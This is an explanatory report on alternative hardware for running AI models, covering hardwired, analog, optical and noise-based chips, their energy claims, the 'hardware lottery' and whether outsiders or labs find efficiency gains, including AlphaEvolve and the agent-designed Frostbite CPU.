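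Groq also used SRAM, but on chips of ordinary size. Its first chip held only about 230 MB, so a 16 GB model had to be spread over about 70 chips. In December 2025, NVIDIA agreed to license Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Three months later, it unveiled the Groq 3, a chip based on that technology. According to AI Central, NVIDIA also took on much of Groq's design team. The idea moved quickly from a small competitor to the market leader's products, so it is part of the trend that forecasters already extrapolate.

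Etched, a California start-up, builds the type of calculation into its chip but not the weights. The chip, Sohu, runs only transformers, the family of networks built from attention and feed-forward blocks. The company claimed in 2024 that a server with eight Sohu chips could generate over 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. That figure is a total across many users. Sohu still reads its weights from separate memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed for a single user, unlike the HC1's.

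In December 2026, the Dutch start-up EUCLYD claimed a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency. A gain that large is conceivable over a GPU serving one user, because most of the energy is used to fetch data. A busy GPU avoids most of this waste by sharing each fetch of a weight among a hundred or more users. A hundredfold gain over a well-run server would therefore be much more surprising, and independent tests would need to use such a server as the baseline.

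OpenAI's well-funded team worked with the chip company Broadcom to build Jalapeño, a more flexible chip for language-model inference. OpenAI reports that it does up to 1.9 times as much work per watt. SemiAnalysis tested the chip on several leading open models and found that it beat every NVIDIA, AMD and Google chip available for comparison. SemiAnalysis also describes Jalapeño as a general chip that performs well across different kinds of inference, so OpenAI can keep using it as its models change.

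### When does a frozen chip pay for itself?

Fixing more of a model in the hardware lets a designer leave out more circuitry, but the chip can then work with fewer changes to the model. A GPU can run almost any new network. Sohu would have no use if laboratories abandoned transformers, and the HC1 loses most of its value as soon as people prefer a different model.

Suppose an H200 costs $30,000 and writes 15,000 tokens a second in total for five years, while a hardwired card costs $3,000 and writes 17,000. The card's price is roughly what Taalas's figure of 0.75 cents would imply over ten months of constant use. The card arrives two months after the model's release, so it can be used for ten months if people replace the model after 12 months, but for only four if they replace it after six.

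| Hardware | Months in use | Hardware cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 60 | 1.3 cents |
| Hardwired card, model replaced after 12 months | 10 | 0.7 cents |
| Hardwired card, model replaced after 6 months | 4 | 1.7 cents |

Electricity would add about 0.1 cents for the H200 and less for the hardwired card. The hardwired card costs about half as much per token as the GPU if the model lasts a year, but more if it lasts six months.

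More generally, let $g$ be the number of tokens per second that a dollar of hardwired chips buys, divided by the number that a dollar of GPUs buys. If a GPU lasts $L$ months and people replace the model after $M$ months, the hardwired chip is cheaper when

$$g > \frac{L}{M-2}$$

If a GPU lasts five years, the hardwired card is cheaper only when $g$ exceeds 6 for a model that lasts 12 months, or 15 for a model that lasts six months. In the example, $g$ is about 11, so the card would be cheaper only for the 12-month model. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* describes a disagreement over whether GPUs stay useful for two to three years or for more than five. If a GPU lasts three years, the thresholds fall to 3.6 and 9, and the hardwired card would be cheaper in both cases.

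The example assumes that the card is always busy and ignores the cost of new masks. If masks for a new design cost $600,000, they would add $600 to each card in a run of 1,000, but $6,000 in a run of 100, tripling the card's price. Operators can also move GPUs to another model when demand changes. Hardwiring therefore suits models with heavy, steady traffic.

People disagree about how long such models last. The Next Platform argues that major releases are becoming less frequent and that users grow attached to the model they have. According to AI Central, companies often keep a tested version in service for months or years, even though new models appear every week. XPU.pub is more skeptical, concluding that models change too quickly for the gains to justify the risk in general computing, but that limited flexibility may be enough for embedded systems that rarely need an update. A small speech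 model in a household device could suit this approach, since the owner already expects to keep the hardware for years.

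## Could light, analog circuits or random noise replace digital arithmetic?

Taalas's chip stores its weights unusually but still calculates with ones and zeros. Some physicists and electrical engineers want to do the arithmetic with a physical process instead, such as currents adding up on a wire, light dimming in a filter, or random noise flipping a switch. They report cutting energy use by factors of 100 to 90,000. Most of these figures come from simulations or projections, and many cover only one step of the calculation. The most complete device, an optical processor from Lightmatter, uses more energy per operation than NVIDIA's H200 does at its rated speed.

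Computing with light, analog circuits or random noise might save time and energy, but it can't solve any problem that a digital computer can't. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that an exact voltage could in theory hold unlimited information, but that this advantage disappears once a machine has to tolerate small errors.

### Multiplying with resistors

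An analog circuit represents a number as the size of a voltage or current. In analog in-memory computing, each weight is the conductance of a small component, or how easily current flows through it. Each input is applied as a voltage, and by Ohm's law, the current through a component equals the voltage times the conductance, which is the input times the weight. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. A grid of these components can therefore multiply a list of inputs by a whole matrix in one step.

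Suppose a layer has two inputs, 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and two output wires. The conductances, in millionths of a siemens, are:

| Input | To output wire 1 | To output wire 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 V | 10 | 30 |
| 0.2 V | 20 | 5 |

The currents on the two wires, in millionths of an amp, are then

$$I_1 = 0.1 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 20 = 5, \qquad I_2 = 0.1 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 5 = 4$$

The grid does all four multiplications and both additions at once. Like the Taalas chip, it doesn't need to fetch weights from memory. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers often use two components per weight and subtract one current from the other.

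Components that keep their conductance without power suit a network's weights, which stay the same during inference. They suit the KV cache badly because it changes with every token. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) points out that rewriting these components is slow, takes a lot of energy, and wears them out too soon for this use.

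### Attention with stored charge

Leroux and colleagues designed attention hardware around another component, the gain cell, which stores a number as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The circuit can write a cell in 10 nanoseconds and read it without erasing it. For each new token, an attention head works as follows:

1. It writes the token's key into one grid of cells and its value into another.
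2. It turns each number in the query into a pulse of up to 15 nanoseconds. A cell in the first grid passes current only during the pulse, so the charge it delivers is roughly the pulse length times the stored number.
3. The charges from all the cells that hold one token's key add up to that token's score. A circuit converts each positive score into a new pulse and drops the negative ones.
4. These pulses drive the second grid, which adds up the values in proportion to the scores.
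5. A counter measures the result and passes it on as a digital number.

The researchers simulated this design on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. The circuit would take 65 nanoseconds per token and use 6.1 nanojoules per attention head. They also measured attention on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card and concluded that their design would be 300 times as fast and use 90,000 times less energy.

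The comparison exaggerates the gain because the job was too small for the card. One layer of this model has 12 heads, so the figures imply that the card used about 6.6 millijoules per token. The layer's full cache takes up only 3.1 MB at 16 bits, and reading it should take 0.5 to 1 millijoule by Patel and Singh's estimate of the energy needed to fetch data. Idle circuits probably used most of the rest. A card that used energy only for reading would still use 7,000 to 14,000 times as much as the analog design. Ulmann and colleagues, who include Manea, put the saving at up to four orders of magnitude, compared with the five that the 2024 paper claimed. The speed advantage shrinks further, since an H200 could read 3.1 MB in about 0.65 microseconds, only ten times as long as the analog circuit would take.

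The simulated model kept most of GPT-2's accuracy. The middle column below gives results for a model with ordinary attention that Leroux and colleagues trained for as many steps as the analog version.

| Test | Public GPT-2 | Ordinary attention, trained from scratch | Simulated analog attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 43.8% | 42.3% | 43.9% |
| WinoGrande | 51.6% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | 31.1% | 29.7% | 30.2% |
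| LAMBADA | 32.6% | 29.7% | 27.9% |

GPT-2 itself barely beats guessing on some of these tests, so they could hardly have shown any damage. Guessing gives 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on HellaSwag. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a missing word that depends on a longer passage, is more revealing, and the analog version did worst on it.

### Multiplying with light

An optical processor represents a number by the strength of a beam of light. It multiplies by sending the beam through a modulator, which lets through an adjustable share of the light. If the input has a strength of 0.6 and the modulator passes half of it, the output has a strength of 0.3. A detector adds several beams by producing a current proportional to their total strength.

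The company Lightmatter built a working processor on this principle and described it in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). According to Physics World, it has four optical cores, each of which multiplies by a 128-by-128 matrix of weights. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* reports that it ran ResNet, an image-recognition network, and BERT, a language model, with accuracy comparable to that of electronic chips.

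The processor gets this accuracy from a method much like llama.cpp's block quantization, which *The Bright Side of AI* describes. This method lets the processor run existing models unchanged.

The processor performs about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H200 running at its full 16-bit rate on 700 watts. The comparison is approximate because the two use different number formats and chips rarely reach their full rate in practice. But optical multiplication clearly has not yet produced a large energy saving over the best digital chips.

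The processor also does little for a single user of a language model. Its four cores hold 65,536 weights in total, so running Llama 3 8B would take about 122,000 loads of weights from memory for every token. Physics World reports that the design could grow to 512 by 512 weights on one chip, which would still require about 30,000 loads. The processor is better suited to prefill or large batches, where many inputs use the same weights.

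Lightmatter has since shifted its effort from computing with light to connecting chips with it. The foreword to the company's *A New Kind of Computer* describes it as fully committed to this work and presents the processor as a look at what may come later. Large clusters of chips already need to move data over a distance, and light does this well.

Other groups are still working on optical calculation. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* describes a second processor, from Lightelligence in Boston, whose design appeared in *Nature* on the same day. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes short delays. Microsoft's analog optical computer uses light for the multiplications and analog electronics for the non-linear steps between them, according to the company's contribution to *Roadmap on Neuromorphic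 Photonics* (2025). Keeping both kinds of step analog could avoid many conversions to digital form. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) presented the machine in *Nature*. Microsoft intends it for both neural networks and optimization problems, but does not describe it as a general-purpose computer.

### Sampling with noise

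Some AI systems need random choices as well as multiplication. A diffusion model, for example, creates an image by starting from random dots and removing the noise in steps. Thermodynamic computing uses the natural electrical noise in transistors as a source of randomness. Digital chips spend energy to keep that noise from affecting the result, and then calculate random numbers separately.

The basic part in the hardware of Extropic, a start-up in this field, is the pbit, a circuit that flips at random between −1 and +1. An input voltage controls how often it takes each value. In a grid of connected pbits, the chance that pbit $i$ becomes +1 is

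$$P(x_i = +1) = \sigma\Big(2\beta\big(\textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j + h_i\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x_j$ is the value of a neighbor, $J_{ij}$ the weight of the connection, $h_i$ the pbit's own bias and $\beta$ a fixed scale. If $\beta$ is 1 and the terms in the inner bracket add up to 0.5, the pbit becomes +1 about 73% of the time. After many rounds of such updates, the grid mostly shows patterns that its weights make likely. Training sets the weights so that these patterns resemble the data.

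A single grid has trouble with varied images. If it has learned dogs and airplanes, almost every pattern between the two is very unlikely, so changing one pbit at a time seldom turns a dog into an airplane. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, avoid this by chaining up to eight grids. Each removes only part of the noise, so none has to learn widely separated patterns.

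They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with every pixel reduced to black or white. They estimate that their hardware could match the image quality of GPU-based models with about 10,000 times less energy. This is a projection. The team simulated the grids on GPUs and measured only the random-number circuit on a real chip. For the rest, they used the formula

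$$E = T\,K\,L^2 E_{\text{cell}}$$

with $T$ grids, $K = 250$ rounds of updates, $L^2$ pbits per grid and about 2 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for each update of a pbit. Their largest model has about 50,000 pbits in all, which gives 25 nanojoules per image. They calculated the GPU's energy from the manufacturer's efficiency rating, which flatters the GPU, so the baseline is not the main problem. The greater doubts concern the circuits that they have not built and the simplicity of the images.

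Extropic's next chip, Z1, will test part of the projection. The company's *From One to One Billion* (2026) describes a chip with 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbors, that takes over 50 million samples a second and uses less than one watt. Extropic has finished the design for manufacture and plans early access in 2027. If every pbit updates 50 million times a second, one watt allows 74 femtojoules per update, 37 times the projected figure. The chip may use far less than a watt, but at a full watt the 10,000-fold saving would shrink to about 270-fold.

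Existing thermodynamic hardware is much smaller. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit board with eight connected cells, built at Normal Computing, another start-up. The board drew random samples and inverted matrices. Press coverage sometimes fails to distinguish hardware from simulation. Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks* reported in 2026 that scientists had built a computer that generates images from noise, but Stephen Whitelam's *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) demonstrated the method in a digital simulation.

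### Conversion, precision and leaking charge

The rest of a computer is digital, so an analog part needs converters at its inputs and outputs. A grid with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs does $n^2$ multiplications and needs $2n$ conversions. That gives $n/2$ multiplications per conversion, or 32 for a 64-by-64 grid and 256 for a 512-by-512 one. Larger grids therefore need fewer conversions per multiplication, but wire resistance distorts the signals more as a grid grows, so Leroux and colleagues limited theirs to 64 by 64.

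They also avoided converters between the two grids by sending pulses from one to the other. Even so, digital control and routing would use about 4 of each head's 6.1 nanojoules. If the grids and their pulse circuits used no energy, the total would fall only to 4.3 nanojoules.

Each extra bit of precision makes conversion harder because it doubles the number of levels a converter must distinguish. An exact sum of 64 products of 4-bit and 3-bit numbers can be as large as 6,720, which takes 13 bits to represent. The attention circuit uses 4-bit inputs and 3-bit stored values but distinguishes only 32 levels, or 5 bits, in its output. GPT-2 apparently works fairly well despite this loss of precision. Larger models may not, and nobody has shown that they do on this hardware.

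Stored charge also leaks away. In the silicon version of the gain cell, it falls to 37% in 5 milliseconds. The simulation assumes that GPT-2's 12 layers take under a microsecond per token in total, so the oldest of 1,024 tokens loses only about 15% of its charge, but that time covers only attention. If the whole model took 59 microseconds per token, like the Taalas chip, the charge would fall to 37% after 85 tokens. At the H200's 3.3 milliseconds per token, almost half the charge would leak away before the next token. Cells made from newer oxide materials can hold their charge for seconds, which would largely solve this problem, but factories have less experience with them.

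The oxide cells are also needed to save space. Leroux and colleagues estimate that one head with a 1,024-token window would occupy half a square millimeter if built with them. At that density, the cache of Llama 3 8B for a single text of about 4,000 tokens would need roughly 1,000 square millimeters, more than the whole Taalas chip. Serving 128 users with texts of that length would take about 160 chips the size of the Taalas chip, unless manufacturers could stack the cells in layers.

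Thermodynamic chips may be easier to manufacture. Earlier designs relied on magnetic components that chip factories have not yet combined closely with ordinary transistors, but Jelinčič and colleagues use only transistors. They simulated about 200 copies of their random-number circuit under each of three manufacturing conditions and found that it worked reliably. Mass production is still some way off. Extropic (2026) announced in July that it had signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, partly to prepare an American factory to make its chips.

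### What is a free step worth?

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from skipping neurons, applies to energy as well as time. If a step uses 80% of a system's energy and its replacement uses none, the system still uses the other 20%, so it becomes only five times as efficient. The table gives the whole-system gain in this and other cases.

| Share of energy in the replaced step | Step improves 10 times | Step improves 100 times | Step improves 10,000 times |
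|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 |

Beyond a certain point, improving the step further adds little to the overall gain. If the step accounts for 80% of the total, improving it 10,000-fold instead of 100-fold raises the overall gain only from 4.8-fold to 5.0-fold.

Analog attention on a busy server comes close to the 80% case. An H200 serving Llama 3 8B to 128 users with 4,000-token texts reads 84.7 GB per step, 81% of it from the caches. If energy use is proportional to the data read, attention that used no energy would make the server 5.3 times as efficient. For one user with a text of that length, the cache is 3% of the data, so the gain would be 3%. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that large overall savings require changes to every part of the model, and suggest adding in-memory hardware for the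 weights. An 8-billion-weight model would need about two million 64-by-64 grids.

Noise hardware can save even less energy in ordinary diffusion models. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) divides their work into running a neural network and drawing random samples. In a large image generator, the network does nearly all of the calculation. If sampling used 1% of the energy, eliminating that use would save only 1%.

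In Extropic's own research, the estimated energy advantage shrank sharply on harder data. Jelinčič and colleagues also generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Black-and-white pixels were not enough for these images, so they added a conventional neural network to translate between the photographs and the pbits. This network was about a tenth the size of the one in a purely conventional system of equal quality. They estimate a total energy saving of roughly tenfold, far below the 10,000-fold saving for the clothing pictures, because the digital part uses most of the energy.

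### Training networks for the hardware

People who work on this hardware answer that the share of energy used by the step it replaces can change. Today's networks suit GPUs because researchers designed them for GPUs, and a different network could do more of its computation on the efficient part of the new hardware. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), which argues for chips built around physical processes, identifies diffusion models and random sampling as good candidates because they can tolerate or even use noise.

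There is some evidence that existing networks can be adapted to analog hardware. When Leroux and colleagues switched their GPT-2 model from idealized cells to realistic ones, its perplexity rose to 1,757. They brought it down to 21, before any further training, by adjusting the scale and offset of each layer's signals until their average and spread matched those of the idealized model. Starting from the public GPT-2 weights also shortened training. An intermediate version with most of the hardware's limits matched GPT-2 in under 3,000 training steps, compared with over 13,000 for a model trained from scratch.

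Software can also compensate for errors without a new network. *ASSERT* (2026) changes how much randomness a diffusion model adds at each step to allow for errors that persist in analog in-memory hardware.

Redesigning the network itself is a larger step. Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* objects that chips with probabilistic bits require users to train new models. Normal sells a competing approach, but the objection is fair, and tree layers and ternary weights face a similar obstacle. In UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, Kerem Çamsarı, who co-founded a start-up for such hardware, says "the real question" is whether machines based on randomness can beat conventional ones in cost and speed on suitable tasks.

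Extropic has begun to test the idea on language models. Its *Z1T* (2026) presents a family of models that resemble transformers but fit the Z1 chip. They use 4-bit weights, and each output depends on only four inputs, compared with 4,096 or more in Llama 3 8B. The chip averages many random samples to get an ordinary number. An FPGA, a digital chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture, handles the operations that don't suit the Z1. The company estimates that generating text this way takes less than a hundredth of the energy it would on NVIDIA's H100, but calls the study preliminary. It has published its training method and the weights of one of the larger models, so outsiders can test how well that model writes, but they can't check its energy use until the chips are available.

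## Do outsiders find what a research field overlooks?

Extropic had to design new language models for its noise-based chip because existing ones suit GPUs. Anyone whose idea needs different hardware faces the same problem, so researchers can overlook a good idea without testing it fairly. Studies of other sciences suggest that outsiders are good at finding such ideas, at least when testing them takes few resources. But the largest measured gains in training language models came from insiders at large laboratories. One of those laboratories already uses an AI system to search for faster programs and circuits.

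### Ideas that suit the available machines

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for the advantage that ideas gain by suiting existing machines and software. Neural networks lacked this advantage for about three decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change, by 1963 and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. CPUs handled long sequences of varied instructions well, but they were slow at the large matrix multiplications neural networks need because they moved data to and from memory through a single narrow channel. Engineers built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, but mostly for logic programming, which represents knowledge as explicit rules. Logic programmers also had well-suited languages in LISP and Prolog, while neural network researchers had nothing comparable until Matlab in 1992.

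The hardware lottery can hide even a large gain. Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the usual operations, but a GPU performs them at a twentieth of its usual speed. The method then takes twice as long as the standard one, and anyone who timed it would probably drop it. Capsule networks may be a real example. They include unusual steps meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. According to a 2019 paper that Hooker cites, these steps ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. This makes capsule networks slower to test, but it doesn't show that they are better.

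An outsider whose idea needs a new kind of chip needs a lot of money. Hooker cites a cost of $30 million to $80 million and a development time of two to three years for a new chip, and says it pays off only if people use it for the same purpose for more than three years. Algorithms can change within weeks or months, as Yazdanbakhsh points out, so chip designers concentrate on calculations they expect to stay in use. The more specialized chips become, the more expensive it is to pursue an idea that doesn't suit them. Yazdanbakhsh worries, for example, that chips built around transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing one token at a time.

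The lottery also helps by concentrating effort on methods people can use immediately. Chip makers sometimes correct the bias. By 2020, for example, they had begun to sell chips that could skip some zero weights, a compression method that earlier hardware handled poorly. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can rerun history with different chips, so the size of the effect is largely a matter of judgment.

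### Has AI research become narrower?

If the hardware lottery were strong, researchers should be crowding into fewer topics. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the variety of topics in AI preprints and found that it had stopped growing in the years before the study. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation.

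This is weaker evidence of neglect than the title suggests. The field was growing quickly, and if a field grows tenfold with the same mix of topics, ten times as many people work on each minority topic. The data also end before ChatGPT, which drew far more people and money to a single type of model.

Researchers in a large field may still struggle to notice what its minorities produce. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. New papers rarely became highly cited, and the few that did seldom gained their readers gradually. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on work they know.

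Deep learning is a very large field, so this probably applies to proposals for new kinds of network, which people have to read and think about before they spend money on a test. It matters less for a faster program such as FlashAttention, because operators could check the speedup by timing it.

### How outsiders do when they can compete

The most direct evidence about outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies posted research problems and offered prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems, which attracted more than 12,000 scientists. The companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and found a winner for about 30% of the problems. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. Women also did better than men, which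 Jeppesen and Lakhani link to women's position outside the scientific establishment.

However, the contestants chose which problems to work on. A chemist who enters a biology contest has probably noticed that a method from chemistry might work, so the result doesn't mean that a random chemist would beat a biologist. The companies also posted problems they had not been able to solve, which favors people with unusual methods. And even if each outsider is more likely to succeed, outsiders may still make only a small share of the breakthroughs. If 10,000 insiders each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a breakthrough and 500 outsiders each have a 1-in-500 chance, the insiders will make about ten breakthroughs and the outsiders about one.

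Developing some of the software for running networks closely resembles these contests. The problem is easy to state, and a programmer with a laptop can measure whether a new quantization format is faster or more accurate. Contributors to llama.cpp improved its formats in much this way. Chip design fits the pattern badly because a contestant can rarely afford to build a chip, and the companies that could test a design would have to trust it for years.

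In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied a different obstacle, the influence of a field's leaders. They compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leaders had lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published about 9% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The timing of these deaths had little to do with the state of the research, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of insiders and outsiders.

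Most of these newcomers were themselves life scientists, so they resemble a deep learning researcher who changes topic more than a physicist or a hobbyist. The study supports the view that a dominant approach can keep good work out of a field, and this could easily happen with algorithms. With chips, the main obstacles are money and existing software, which would remain even if any one person left.

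The study that comes closest to addressing ideas from distant fields is Shi and Evans's *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines* (2023). They used tens of millions of papers and patents to build a model that predicts which topics will appear together and which journals a paper will cite together. They counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combinations a low probability. Surprising papers were much more likely to be among the top 10% by citations. Surprising papers came most often from researchers in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant one, and less often from people or teams with a mixed background.

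Optical computing fits this pattern well, since optics specialists have published neural network processors in *Nature*. It also shows the limits of the measure, because Lightmatter's processor attracted wide attention but used no less energy per operation than an H200. Shi and Evans could count only published ideas, and many imported ideas probably fail before publication. Their result suggests that distant fields are a good place to look for influential ideas about algorithms and chips, but it provides little evidence about how many of those ideas would lower the cost of running a model.

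### Where the largest training gains came from

The strongest evidence for insiders concerns training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to the same performance by a factor of 22,000.

Researchers trained small language models and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because the effects of some partly overlapped.

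They then compared the LSTM with the transformer at different scales. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 at a modest level of accuracy to 29 at a higher one. Extending the trend gave a gain of 77 at the amounts of computation typical of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues combined this with estimates for other changes:

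| Change | Estimated gain at 2023's scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 |
| Improvements whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The top two rows account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Both advances came from large laboratories. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind worked out the better balance in 2022, correcting a rule that OpenAI had published two years earlier.

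The exact figures are uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues also traced techniques, not the people behind them, and many techniques had academic roots. More importantly, they counted training operations, so they left out FlashAttention, which saves time without removing operations. Their results don't show who has done most to make trained models more efficient to run. Insiders did produce one large gain there, though. According to Yazdanbakhsh, Google's first AI chip, built for inference, did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as its contemporaries.

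Insiders also have an advantage in recognizing gains that grow with scale. Someone who could pay for only the small experiments would have seen the transformer's 7.9-fold or 29-fold gain, but would have had no direct evidence of a 352-fold one. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a researcher with a small budget would reject them.

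In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), Saphra, Cho and colleagues are more optimistic about small groups. They argue that gains in algorithmic efficiency usually hold across scales, so a method developed on cheap hardware can also work in a data center. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support this, since most of the smaller improvements helped about equally at every scale tested. The disagreement therefore matters most for new kinds of network, which outsiders can rarely afford to test at full size.

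Saphra and colleagues base their optimism on the history of machine translation. In 2005, Google showed that far more text and more than a thousand processor cores could greatly improve translation, and many academics feared their work had become pointless. Large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for several years. In 2013, the clear winner was a group of academic translation researchers with modest hardware, working outside the large companies. They won mainly thanks to KenLM, a program that efficiently handled large language models of the older, word-counting type.

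The same history shows that a laboratory can search thoroughly for neglected ideas. Academics often improved small translation systems by adding information about grammar or meaning, and Google tested the promising methods at full scale. Yet that generation of Google's system still worked by looking up phrases in a table when Google retired it.

### Would laboratories find a new approach themselves?

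In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who think human-level AI is far away because it needs a new approach. He argues that laboratories have no reason to risk switching approaches while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, in his view, they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then resume where it left off.

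Alexander estimates how soon a new approach might arrive with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that takes the time already passed as a guide to the time still to come. If $a$ years have passed since the last advance of this size, one version gives the chance of another within $t$ years as

$$\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old. A rule that uses only this age gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter because there are many more AI researchers now and AI systems will increasingly help them.

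Alexander's argument is about what AI can do, not what it costs to run. Laboratories don't need to wait for a crisis before they look for cheaper inference, because any saving is worth money immediately. NVIDIA's license for Groq's technology and AMD's purchase of Taalas show that chip companies already buy such ideas from small competitors. But Alexander also assumes that a laboratory could quickly give a new approach all the computation it needed, which is true only if the approach runs well on existing chips. If it ran as badly on them as capsule networks did, the laboratory might have to wait years for new chips.

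If Alexander is right, an outside idea could succeed without pushing progress above its trend. A new method that arrives just as an old one stops improving would only keep the trend going.

### Can AI systems search the neglected ground?

A search program can pursue unfashionable ideas as easily as fashionable ones, as long as it can measure the result. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such a system. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes.

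AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models by 23% on average over a version tuned by experts. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the routine had taken up only about 5% of it. AlphaEvolve also made the FlashAttention code in a model Google runs on GPUs 32% faster for the case engineers cared about. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future Google chip, although Google's ordinary design software independently found the same bits.

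In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. This was a discovery in a problem that people had studied for decades, but it saves only 2% of the multiplications and does not directly make language models faster.

These are Google's own figures, and they show useful but modest gains over code and circuits that experts had already improved. The gains belong to the trend, since a large laboratory made them with its own tool. They also leave less for outsiders to discover, because such a search can find obscure tricks that speed up existing code.

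Architect Labs, a Palo Alto start-up, claims to have used AI for a much wider search. In November 2026, it announced that AI agents had designed Frostbite, a CPU with a new instruction set. According to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, people chose the target programs and the criteria for success, and the agents read research papers, compared designs and took one as far as a detailed chip layout.

Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, which the computer scientist Yves Lafont introduced in 1990. The compiler turns a program into a graph, and the chip repeatedly applies simple rules to pairs of connected nodes. Pairs that are ready for a rule never share a node, so the chip can process many at once. In (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), for example, it could do both additions at the same time without checking whether one depends on the other. Each value also has only one owner, so each of the chip's 16 processing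 units can keep its data in its own small memory.

The agents worked partly by trial and error. *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that they began with a 141-page design document, which Architect Labs later deleted because many of its estimates were far from physically realistic. The agents then tested changes on a software model that ran about 200 times as fast as a detailed simulation. The model's power estimates were at first wrong by as much as 250%, and the agents corrected the model until the error fell below 5%. They tried 58 improvements and kept 37.

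Architect Labs compared four of the processing units with a CPU core of similar size. The figures below show how many times as much work Frostbite did per watt.

| Test programs | Frostbite's advantage |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 4.59 |
| The 10 that the agents used for tuning | 6.02 |
| The 15 held back until the end | 3.83 |
| Best held-back program, a two-dimensional convolution | 23.12 |
| Worst held-back program, a recursive calculation | 1.15 |

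The held-back programs are the fairest test, and Downing (2026) notes in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that the lead is smaller on them. All the figures come from simulation because nobody has manufactured the chip. The comparison core is a simple design that executes instructions in order, and for legal reasons Architect Labs will not name it. The company plans to test against stronger CPUs.

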